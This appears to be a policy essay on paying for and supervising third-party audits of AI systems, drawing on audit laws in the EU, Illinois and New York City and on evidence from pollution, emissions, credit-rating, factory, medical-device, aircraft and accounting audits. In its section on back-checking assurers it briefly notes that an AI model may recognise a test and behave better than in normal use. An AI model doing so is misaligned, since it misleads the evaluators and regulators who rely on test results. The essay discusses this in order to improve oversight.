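Article 43 of the EU's AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring. The act is often wrongly described as requiring outside certification of all high-risk AI.

Notified bodies mainly assess two groups of AI systems. The first is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers can assess their own systems if they have fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications, but need a notified body if those don't exist or they have applied only part of them. The second is AI in products that already need outside approval under EU safety law, including many medical devices. The X-ray model would need a notified body for this reason, and would have needed one before the AI Act.

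A New York employer needs an outside audit of its hiring tool, but the vendor of the same tool in Paris can check its own work, even though the law there is much longer and more demanding. The Paris vendor has to examine far more than selection rates, including the quality of its data and human oversight of the tool. Because the vendor can do this itself, the law creates very little business for third-party assurers.

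When a provider needs a notified body, it normally chooses and pays one. For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, however, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. This removes the provider's choice in some of the most sensitive cases, but it also means one part of the state checks a product meant for another.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, also postpones the rules for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission argued for more time because the standards were late. This is reasonable, since a notified body can hardly certify a product against an unfinished standard, but the delay is hard on a laboratory that had already hired people for 2026.

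### What a legal duty leaves unpaid

Assurers may still need public money even when the law forces companies to buy assurance. One reason is that these laws can take effect late. New York City began enforcing its law six months later than planned, Illinois legislators moved their effective date from 2027 to 2028, and the EU postponed its rules by a year or more. Suppose a firm hires ten specialists at $200,000 a year each to be ready on time. A 16-month delay then costs it about $2.7 million in salaries before the first compulsory audit. A big accounting firm can move the ten people to other work, but a start-up may close. A temporary grant or an early public contract could keep the start-up open.

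Auditors also depend more on each client when there are few potential customers. Illinois's thresholds will probably cover only a handful of companies. If eight companies each pay $2 million a year for an audit, the whole market is worth $16 million a year, and a small firm with two of these clients would lose half its audit income if one left. New York City has far more potential customers, so each one matters less to an auditor, but the work is cheap and simple.

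A legal duty also creates demand only for the work it describes. New York City's regulations require a ratio, so employers there do not need to fund research into why a hiring tool rejects qualified women. An Illinois developer must pay for a compliance audit, but has no duty to pay for a better test of whether a model can help make a weapon. Such a test is a public good, so public research money is still the obvious source of funding for it, even in a market full of compulsory audits.

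Subsidy, by contrast, can prepare testers without bringing them many clients. Singapore gave testers introductions, guidance and free accreditation, and a small group of companies took part. A legal duty could bring testers many more clients, who could choose from the firms already accredited. It would be better to develop the methods and the list of competent firms before the duty begins than to find out in the first year that no firm can do the audits properly.

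Assurance firms would still get most of their income from the companies they inspect, so the risk of client capture would remain. A legislature can reduce that risk without spending taxpayers' money. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to split the state's cost of administering the law among them. It could add the cost of the audits to that fee and choose the auditors itself.

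## When the inspected company pays

The audit laws in Illinois and New York City let the inspected company choose and pay its assurer. A government grant can buy such an assurer better tools, but when a client's product fails, that client is still paying the assurer. Inspectors of factories, cars and bonds have worked under the same arrangement for decades, and researchers have measured how it affects their findings.

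### When a false pass pays

Suppose an assurer finds a serious fault and cares only about money. It does better by hiding the fault if

F > p × D

Here F is the future fees the assurance firm would lose by reporting the failure, p is the chance that someone detects a false pass, and D is the penalty if they do.

In a hypothetical example, an assurer discovers that an X-ray model misses too many cancers on scans from portable machines. The vendor pays the assurer €150,000 a year and would normally stay for another four years, which is worth €600,000. If the assurer fails the model, there is a 50% chance that the vendor will leave, so an honest report reduces the assurer's expected fees by €300,000. A false pass has a 5% chance of being detected and the penalty is €2 million, so the expected penalty is €100,000. The assurer can therefore expect to be €200,000 better off if it passes the model.

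Suppose the health ministry assigns assurers to vendors at random and fixes the fee in advance. The vendor can't dismiss the assurer for a bad report, so F falls to zero and the assurer is €100,000 better off reporting honestly. Alternatively, the ministry could let the vendor choose the assurer but raise the chance of detection to 20%. The expected penalty is then €400,000, and the assurer is again €100,000 better off reporting honestly.

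| Arrangement | Fees at risk | Expected penalty | Better for the assurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses, 5% detection | €300,000 | €100,000 | False pass, by €200,000 |
| Random assignment, 5% detection | €0 | €100,000 | Honest report, by €100,000 |
| Vendor chooses, 20% detection | €300,000 | €400,000 | Honest report, by €100,000 |
| Random assignment, 20% detection | €0 | €400,000 | Honest report, by €400,000 |

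Either measure is enough in this example, but they work better together. Under random assignment alone, the vendor could still tempt the assurer with a bribe of just over €100,000. With 20% detection as well, the bribe would have to exceed €400,000.

Raising the penalty doesn't always deter false passes, because a firm can't lose more than it has. If an assurer is worth €500,000, a €2 million fine bankrupts it, but with a 20% chance of detection its expected loss is only €100,000, and the false pass is profitable again. For small assurers, it is probably safer to stop vendors from choosing who assesses them than to rely on very large fines.

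Most assurers care about more than money, so the inequality predicts the direction of the pressure on them better than it predicts what any one of them will do.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The strongest evidence on how to relieve this pressure comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, many of the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's water and air, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

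Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. The easiest way to sell an audit below cost was to skip some of the measurements.

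The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
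- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. For particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors also reported some very clean plants as just under the limit, probably because writing down a number was cheaper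 than taking a sample.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because plants had little reason to fear an honest report of a small violation. The regulator threatened to close the plant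 or had its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

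Duflo and colleagues tested the measures as a package, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of changing who pays. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an unsupervised auditor could have pocketed the extra money. A pool without random assignment would also have let plants keep shopping for lenient auditors. Non-randomised comparisons provide weaker evidence on two other parts of the package. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors under the old system seemed to report more accurately after a back-check at one of their plants.

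The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. If the pool paid only for the 163 audits that plants under the new system submitted in the first year, the fees came to about 7.3 million rupees ($147,000). A government could easily have provided that much, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the auditors would have been as honest about, say, a state-owned plant if the state had been paying them.

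The new system also didn't reduce the share of plants that skipped the audit. More than a quarter of all the plants, a similar proportion under each system, submitted no report in the first year. Some had closed, and others disputed that the rules applied to them, much as employers in New York City can decide that the bias audit law doesn't cover their software.

### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

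Fixing the fee doesn't remove the incentive to cheat if the inspector earns more from selling the customer other services. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 testing stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state set the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Most stations were also repair shops, and annual servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost more than $2,200. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, so a station that honestly failed a car risked losing the owner's repair business as well as the test fee.

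An AI assurer that also sells consulting to the vendor it audits has the same problem. If it earns €20,000 from the audit and €200,000 from the consulting, a regulator that controls only the audit fee leaves most of F uncontrolled.

Bennett and colleagues found that stations were more lenient when customers had somewhere else to go. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase means that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby rival had about three times this effect.

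The study was observational, and busy areas differ from quiet ones in many ways. The researchers controlled for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and further comparisons make cheating the most likely explanation. One looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were more stations nearby.

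The other comparison is between cars whose tests were easier and harder to fake. The test reads a car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the stored faults, but this also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. Cars from before 2001 could pass with two indicators unset, and newer cars with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points but had almost no effect on the newer ones. A slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the damage from competition without changing who paid or who chose.

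Public money can pay for AI tests that are harder to fake, which is encouraging. An assurer has fewer ways to cheat if it must submit the full record of a test run, including every scan and answer, rather than only a final score.

The findings on new stations are less encouraging for governments that want to create more assurance firms. Each nearby rival raised a first-year station's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on an established station. But new stations started out stricter, and on these estimates they became more lenient than established ones only with at least five rivals nearby. Many were struggling to stay in business, and 40% closed within a year.

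A start-up that tests AI may be desperate for clients. If a government subsidises ten such firms and lets vendors choose among them, vendors have ten more places to look for a lenient report. This needn't happen if the firms specialise, for example one in medical images and another in cyberattacks. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) found that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche. Grants for specialised work therefore look safer than grants that produce ten firms offering the same audit.

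### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for these judgements, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

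*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

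Because the researchers compared ratings of the same bond, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. S&P also raised its ratings only where it had more to gain, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. But issuers gained bargaining power over S&P when they began paying it, so the study can't separate the effect of receiving a company's money from the effect of fearing the loss of its business.

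*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same history differently. A company that hires a rating agency may share private information with it, so a higher rating could be better informed. The study found that, after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. Ratings raised only as favours should have made the agencies' predictions worse.

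Both explanations could be partly right. An agency can learn more from its clients, become more accurate on average and still favour the clients that pay it most. Better information alone doesn't easily explain why S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with greater conflicts of interest, though risky companies may also have had more to explain. Later evidence supports the concern that fees influence ratings. According to a summary published by the journal Review of Finance, agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to the type of asset that earned them the most. In 2005, they earned two and a half times as much from structured finance, which includes securities built from bundles of loans, as from corporate bonds, and rated structured finance more optimistically. By 2009, they were earning more from corporate bonds and rating those more optimistically instead.

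The argument about information is a serious one in AI, where vendors usually control access. But a law can require a vendor to give access without letting it choose the assurer. The access duty in the Illinois act could apply just as well to an auditor the state chooses.

### Factory audits and the people who carry them out

Big brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labour and locked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

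When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported about 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid (5.9 rather than 6.5). When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer. These figures come from comparing audits of the same factory, so they don't simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits. However, nobody rechecked the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown.

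The effect of payment seems small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, while plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. A factory that pays for an audit but can't replace the auditor has little power over the report. The two studies measured different things in different industries, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the inequality. F depends on who can take work away from the auditor, and that may not be the company that pays.

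If this is right, a government could get much of the benefit by choosing the assurer and fixing the fee, even if the vendor still paid. It could then spend public money on things that vendors have no reason to buy.

Short and colleagues found that each extra training course completed by the best-trained member of a team was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. Four more courses were associated with about the same increase as having the brand pay instead of the factory. All-male teams reported about 6% or 7% fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams, a difference close to the effect of who paid. A team's training and gender makeup can evidently matter as much as who pays for the inspection, at least when a third party controls the hiring.

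The finding about returning auditors is a reason to send new people from time to time. But Duflo and colleagues point out that assignments of more than a year may work better where learning about a client takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing. AI assurance is probably similar, since an assurer may need months to understand how a developer trains and updates its models. A reasonable compromise would be to assign a firm for three years and require it to change some of its team each year.

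### Does reputation keep assurers honest?

Supporters of client payment argue that an assurer's reputation is its most valuable asset. A firm that passed a dangerous X-ray model could lose all its clients, and one known to be strict might be able to charge more. In the inequality, reputation adds to the penalty for a false pass and reduces the cost of honestly failing a model.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this argument in the same Gujarat market in *What Does Reputation Buy?* They had enough back-checks to measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms working under the old system. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, though the gap was statistically significant for only seven. The worst firm was off by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were roughly accurate and still in business.

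A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few firms this could easily be luck. The more accurate firm's clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or power cuts. This link remained after the researchers accounted for the plants' past pollution.

Duflo and colleagues think that relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. For this to work, the regulator had to know which auditors were good, and its head told the researchers that it did. The regulator also had to be able to impose penalties that plants wanted to avoid, and some plants had to be clean enough to benefit from an honest report.

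Gujarat met all these conditions, and auditors still reported 29% of readings falsely. Reputation kept a few honest firms in business, but the dirtier plants, which are the most important to catch, could hire the others.

The conditions are harder to meet in AI assurance. Hospitals rarely see the reports from Europe's test facilities, and Singapore's sandbox publishes its test methods but not the results. If nobody hears that an assurer has failed a system, its honesty can't improve its reputation. In the invented example, the assurer would need more than €200,000 of new business from buyers who admired its strictness for honesty to be profitable. Publishing audit results would make that new business much more likely and would cost a government very little.

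Leaving AI audits to large firms may not make the audits reliable, even though large firms have more reputation to lose. Enron's auditor was one of the biggest accounting firms in the world, and Duflo and colleagues note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight.

### Checking an AI assurer's work

An engineer in Gujarat could return to a chimney a week or two later and measure the same pollutants in the same way. Some AI tests are almost as easy to repeat. Suppose an assurer reports that the X-ray model misses 5% of cancers on scans from portable machines. If the report is right, a second team that runs the same version on 200 other portable scans with confirmed cancers should find about ten misses. Thirteen misses could easily be chance, but thirty would need an explanation.

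The vendor may have updated the model between the two tests, so a regulator would have to require the vendor to keep a copy of the version that the assurer examined. That rule is simple, but a test whose result depends on the tester's skill is much harder to repeat. One team may fail to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack, while another succeeds after a week of clever prompting. The first team might have been dishonest or lazy, or the second might have had a better idea. A bonus for matching the back-check, like the one in Gujarat, would punish honest teams in such cases. It would be fairer to check whether the first team ran the tests it described and reported everything it found.

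A repeated test can also repeat the same mistake. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains that Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that could guess when a car was being tested and change how it behaved. Laboratory measurements were therefore much less reliable than those taken on the road. An AI model may likewise recognise a test and behave better than it does in normal use, and two honest teams would then agree on the wrong answer. For the X-ray model, the equivalent of a road test would be to compare its results in daily use with what doctors later found.

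Some audits involve hardly any measurement. When an auditor in Illinois decides whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a second team can read the same files and interview the same staff. The second team could discover that the auditor had not opened half of the files, but it might not be able to prove that a generous judgement was dishonest.

These difficulties make back-checks a weaker deterrent. In the invented example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to make an honest audit more profitable than a false pass. If back-checks of AI audits catch only half of all false passes, repeating 20% of audits gives a 10% chance of detection. The expected penalty then falls to €200,000, and a false pass becomes €100,000 more profitable than an honest audit. To reverse this, the government would have to repeat more than 30% of audits or assign the assurers itself. The case for not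 letting the vendor choose the assurer is therefore stronger when the assurer's work is harder to check.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This would be awkward in a factory but easier with software. A regulator could alter a copy of the X-ray model so that it ignores part of the left lung, and send the assurer that copy instead of the original. An assurer that passes the altered copy either didn't check it properly or didn't report what it found. The regulator would have to keep the change from the vendor, who might otherwise warn the assurer.

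Public money could pay for planted faults and back-checks even if vendors still paid for the audits. If an audit costs €150,000 and a back-check €75,000, back-checking one audit in five adds an average of €15,000 per audit, or 10%. But detection won't deter assurers unless it leads to a penalty. Gujarat's regulator could at least strike off a dishonest auditor, whereas many AI assurers have no licence that a regulator could revoke.

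## Certification bodies and financial auditors under public oversight

In Europe, a government can take away a medical device certifier's licence, and in the United States, a public board can bar an accounting firm from auditing listed companies. The certifiers and auditors are still paid by the companies they check. If public supervision is enough to make them reliable, a government could spend its AI assurance budget on supervisors and leave vendors to pay for the audits. Aircraft certification is a more extreme test of this idea, because some of the people who approve Boeing's designs on the US regulator's behalf work for Boeing.

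| Subject of the check | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who supervises the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the EU | Notified bodies | Manufacturer | National authorities, joined by EU experts since 2013 |
| Boeing aircraft | Boeing employees with delegated powers, alongside the regulator's engineers | Boeing, for its own employees | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
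| Accounts of US listed companies | Accounting firms | The company, through a committee of its directors | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |

Each system had a disaster. Afterwards legislators tightened the supervision and left the company paying.

### The PIP breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews.

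EU law required PIP to have a certificate from a notified body, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV audited the factory's quality system. It has always maintained that checking the implants themselves was never its job, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP gave TÜV's auditors thick files about the approved gel and hid everything about the unapproved one.

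The French criminal courts accepted that TÜV was a victim of the fraud, a finding that became final in 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). PIP is therefore not a clear example of client capture, since an honest certifier that reads only what the manufacturer provides can still be fooled. But a certifier that competes for manufacturers' business also has little reason to spend an extra day looking for what the manufacturer would rather hide.

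That day might have been enough to detect the fraud. TÜV called it "undetectable" in a statement quoted by Medical Xpress (2018). A French appeal court disagreed in 2021, pointing to "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). For example, if the invoices cover three tonnes of gel and each implant holds 300 grams, there is enough gel for 10,000 implants. If the factory has shipped 40,000, no record of its quality procedures can explain the other 30,000.

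An AI auditor could do similar sums. If the vendor of the X-ray model says it retests the model on 2,000 scans after every update, the auditor can compare the number of updates with the vendor's computing records. A certificate for management procedures is much more credible if the certifier has done this.

### Suing the certifier

PIP went bankrupt, which left TÜV as the obvious company to sue. The litigation has gone back and forth ever since:

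- In November 2013, a French commercial court held TÜV liable, as described in CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. It awarded about $3,300 to each of some 1,700 women.
- In July 2015, an appeal court cleared TÜV, and hundreds of women had to pay the money back.
- In October 2018, France's top civil court overturned that decision.
- In February 2021, an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, at least €39 million in total.
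- In May 2023, the top court quashed all or part of the judgments that three appeal courts had given in 2021, and sent the case to Lyon.
- In January and June 2024, the top court ruled that the certifier could be liable because it should have made surprise inspections or followed up on suspicious facts, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

Judges have disagreed mainly about what a certifier has to do. In a German case, a patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, and the German court asked the EU's highest court to interpret the law. *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) summarises the answer. A notified body (a certifier such as TÜV) had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but it did have to act once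 it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

The French court overturned the 2015 decision because TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw material records, and so should have investigated further, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). A certifier that had never checked the records might have had a better defence, which gave certifiers an incentive not to look. The 2024 rulings reduce this problem, since a certifier can now be liable for inspections it failed to make.

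Liability raises the penalty for a false pass, but in this case it was still uncertain more than a decade after the fraud came to light. A manager deciding whether to annoy a client may give little weight to a judgment that comes years later, as the 2024 one did.

### Stricter designation and the queues that followed

In 2013, without waiting for the courts, the EU issued a recommendation (reproduced by Lexaris) with benchmarks for assessments and unannounced audits, because notified bodies interpreted the same rules differently. It advised these bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years.

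The same year, the EU introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the European Commission and other countries inspect a notified body alongside its national authority. Until then, each country had designated and supervised its own notified bodies, but a manufacturer could hire one from any member state. A lenient authority could therefore attract business for its notified bodies while patients elsewhere bore much of the risk.

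Many weaker certification bodies left the market or lost part of their licence. The total number of bodies fell from roughly 80 before the reforms to fewer than 60 by the late 2010s. A new EU regulation then required all of them to reapply under stricter rules, and only about 20 had completed the process when the regulation took effect in May 2021.

The regulation also required new certificates for devices already on sale, many of which needed more clinical evidence. When the European Commission proposed a delay in January 2023, it reported that manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for the rest. By 2025 the number of designated bodies had recovered to about 50.

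Stricter designation was only one cause of the queue. Manufacturers applied late and often submitted incomplete files, and Brexit removed the British bodies. But closing bodies and lengthening reviews at the same time sharply reduces capacity. If 80 bodies each complete 300 reviews a year, they complete 24,000 in total. If the authorities close 30 of them and the remaining 50 take twice as long over each review, the total falls to 7,500.

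A backlog of applications also makes it harder for a supervisor to discipline certifiers. With about 6,000 applications waiting, an authority that closed a careless certifier would have delayed hundreds of products, including some that patients needed. The threat of losing a licence works best when other certifiers have room to take over the work, which is another reason to prepare AI assurers before hiring them becomes a legal duty.

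Evidence that the reforms made devices safer is much harder to find. The EU can count its notified bodies and certificates, but nobody seems to have measured how often the stricter bodies catch faults that the old ones would have missed.

### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading.

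The FAA has long delegated part of its work to manufacturers' engineers, partly because it cannot hire enough of its own. Under the scheme Boeing joined in 2009, the company picked the engineers, who reported to Boeing managers rather than directly to the FAA. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the scheme, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

The US House transportation committee published its findings on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in September 2020. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated engineers who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that, in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several delegated engineers knew about this but did not tell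 the FAA.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so a delegated engineer who drew attention to MCAS could have threatened one of the plane's main selling points. FAA supervision was also weak. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new engineer whom a large manufacturer selects for this work, and it assigns them advisers. Managers who interfere with the engineers can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on a critical system.

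In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs. One could expect little more from the reform, because a law can forbid a manager to pressure an engineer over a particular finding, but the manager can still give that engineer a smaller pay rise later without mentioning the finding.

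Developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models, so an AI regulator might be tempted to let a developer's engineers approve safety tests. If it did, it would at least need to control the engineers' appointment and dismissal, and give them someone outside the company to report to.

### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Andersen risked losing both if it refused to approve Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it controlled, and Andersen lost its clients and its business within months.

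Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. That year Congress replaced this peer review with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress also banned auditors from selling several kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors could still sell tax advice to these companies with the approval of the company's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management. This committee, rather than the finance director, now hires the auditor.

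Audited companies still pay their auditors, but the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors, has a separate income. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB collects a compulsory annual fee from listed companies and brokers, and the fee cannot exceed its approved costs. A company therefore cannot withhold its share because it dislikes an inspection.

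The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It selects audits to examine partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say (Liu and Matsuno, 2026, *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*). Inspectors read the working papers and interview the team. If the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, the PCAOB publishes this in a report that names the firm but not the client.

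### Evidence that inspections improved audits

Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, worked at the PCAOB for two years and analysed its confidential inspection data from 2003 to 2013. The board checked that he revealed no secrets but could not stop him from publishing an unfavourable result. His findings appear in Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018).

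After the board's inspectors criticised an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the following year, compared with audits the board had not inspected. Partners, the most senior staff, spent 20% more. Two years later, fewer of these clients had to correct their published accounts. Auditors also worked harder on uninspected audits if the same office or partner had been criticised elsewhere. This is encouraging because the board inspected only about 50 of roughly 1,000 audits a year at each of the largest firms.

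When an audit passed its inspection, however, its quality fell the next year, and the firm later spent fewer hours on it. A pass made another inspection of the same audit less likely, and some firms probably concluded that they had been doing more than they needed to. The decline did not occur among auditors who specialised in the client's industry, perhaps because their clients were paying for better work. Aobdia suggests more random inspections as a remedy.

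Investors also seem to trust company accounts more under the new system. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices responded when a company's profits differed from analysts' forecasts. The same surprise should move the price further if investors trust the accounts more. After the inspections began, the response grew by almost 20%, so a surprise that used to move a share price by 1% would move it by nearly 1.2%.

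Much else changed after Enron, so Gipper and colleagues compared these companies with foreign ones that traded on US exchanges but whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. They found a similar effect among small auditors, which the board first inspected at different times over three years. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, so a simple recovery from the scandal is a less likely explanation. Two of the three researchers had held posts at the PCAOB, but it did not fund the study. The researchers did not measure whether the benefits exceeded the costs, and they could not separate the effect of inspections from the effects of new standards or penalties.

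Some evidence also suggests that supervision removed bad auditors. Liu and Matsuno cite research by DeFond and Lennox which found that inspections led lower-quality firms to leave the market. The number of notified bodies in Europe also fell, but American companies did not face a comparable queue, presumably because the big accounting firms already did most of the auditing.

The accounting industry objects that inspectors exaggerate. According to an article published by NACD, an association of company directors, the industry's Center for Audit Quality calculated that inspectors found about 31% of the audits they examined at the largest firms between 2009 and 2022 deficient, but that only 37 of 4,668 audits led to a serious correction of the accounts. The point is fair, since an auditor can do too little work on accounts that happen to be right. But so few corrections don't prove that the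 other accounts were right, because a company corrects only the errors that someone finds.

### The PCAOB since 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have defunded the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. In June, the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the PCAOB provision changed policy rather than the budget, so it would need 60 votes (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). Former regulators had made a similar argument, noting that the PCAOB gets no money directly from Congress (Accounting Today, *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill*). Its funding through a separate fee may therefore have helped to save it.

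The fee that funds the PCAOB didn't protect it from the SEC, which controls its budget and board. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chair, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair’s Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025). The SEC later removed four of the five board members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. CFO Dive reports that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%.

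*SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million and the fee by 18.4% to $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million. The White House budget office also decided that a law on automatic spending cuts applies to the PCAOB, so the board has to set aside $20.6 million in 2026, even though its money comes from companies rather than taxpayers. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reported in November that the board had approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC must still approve.

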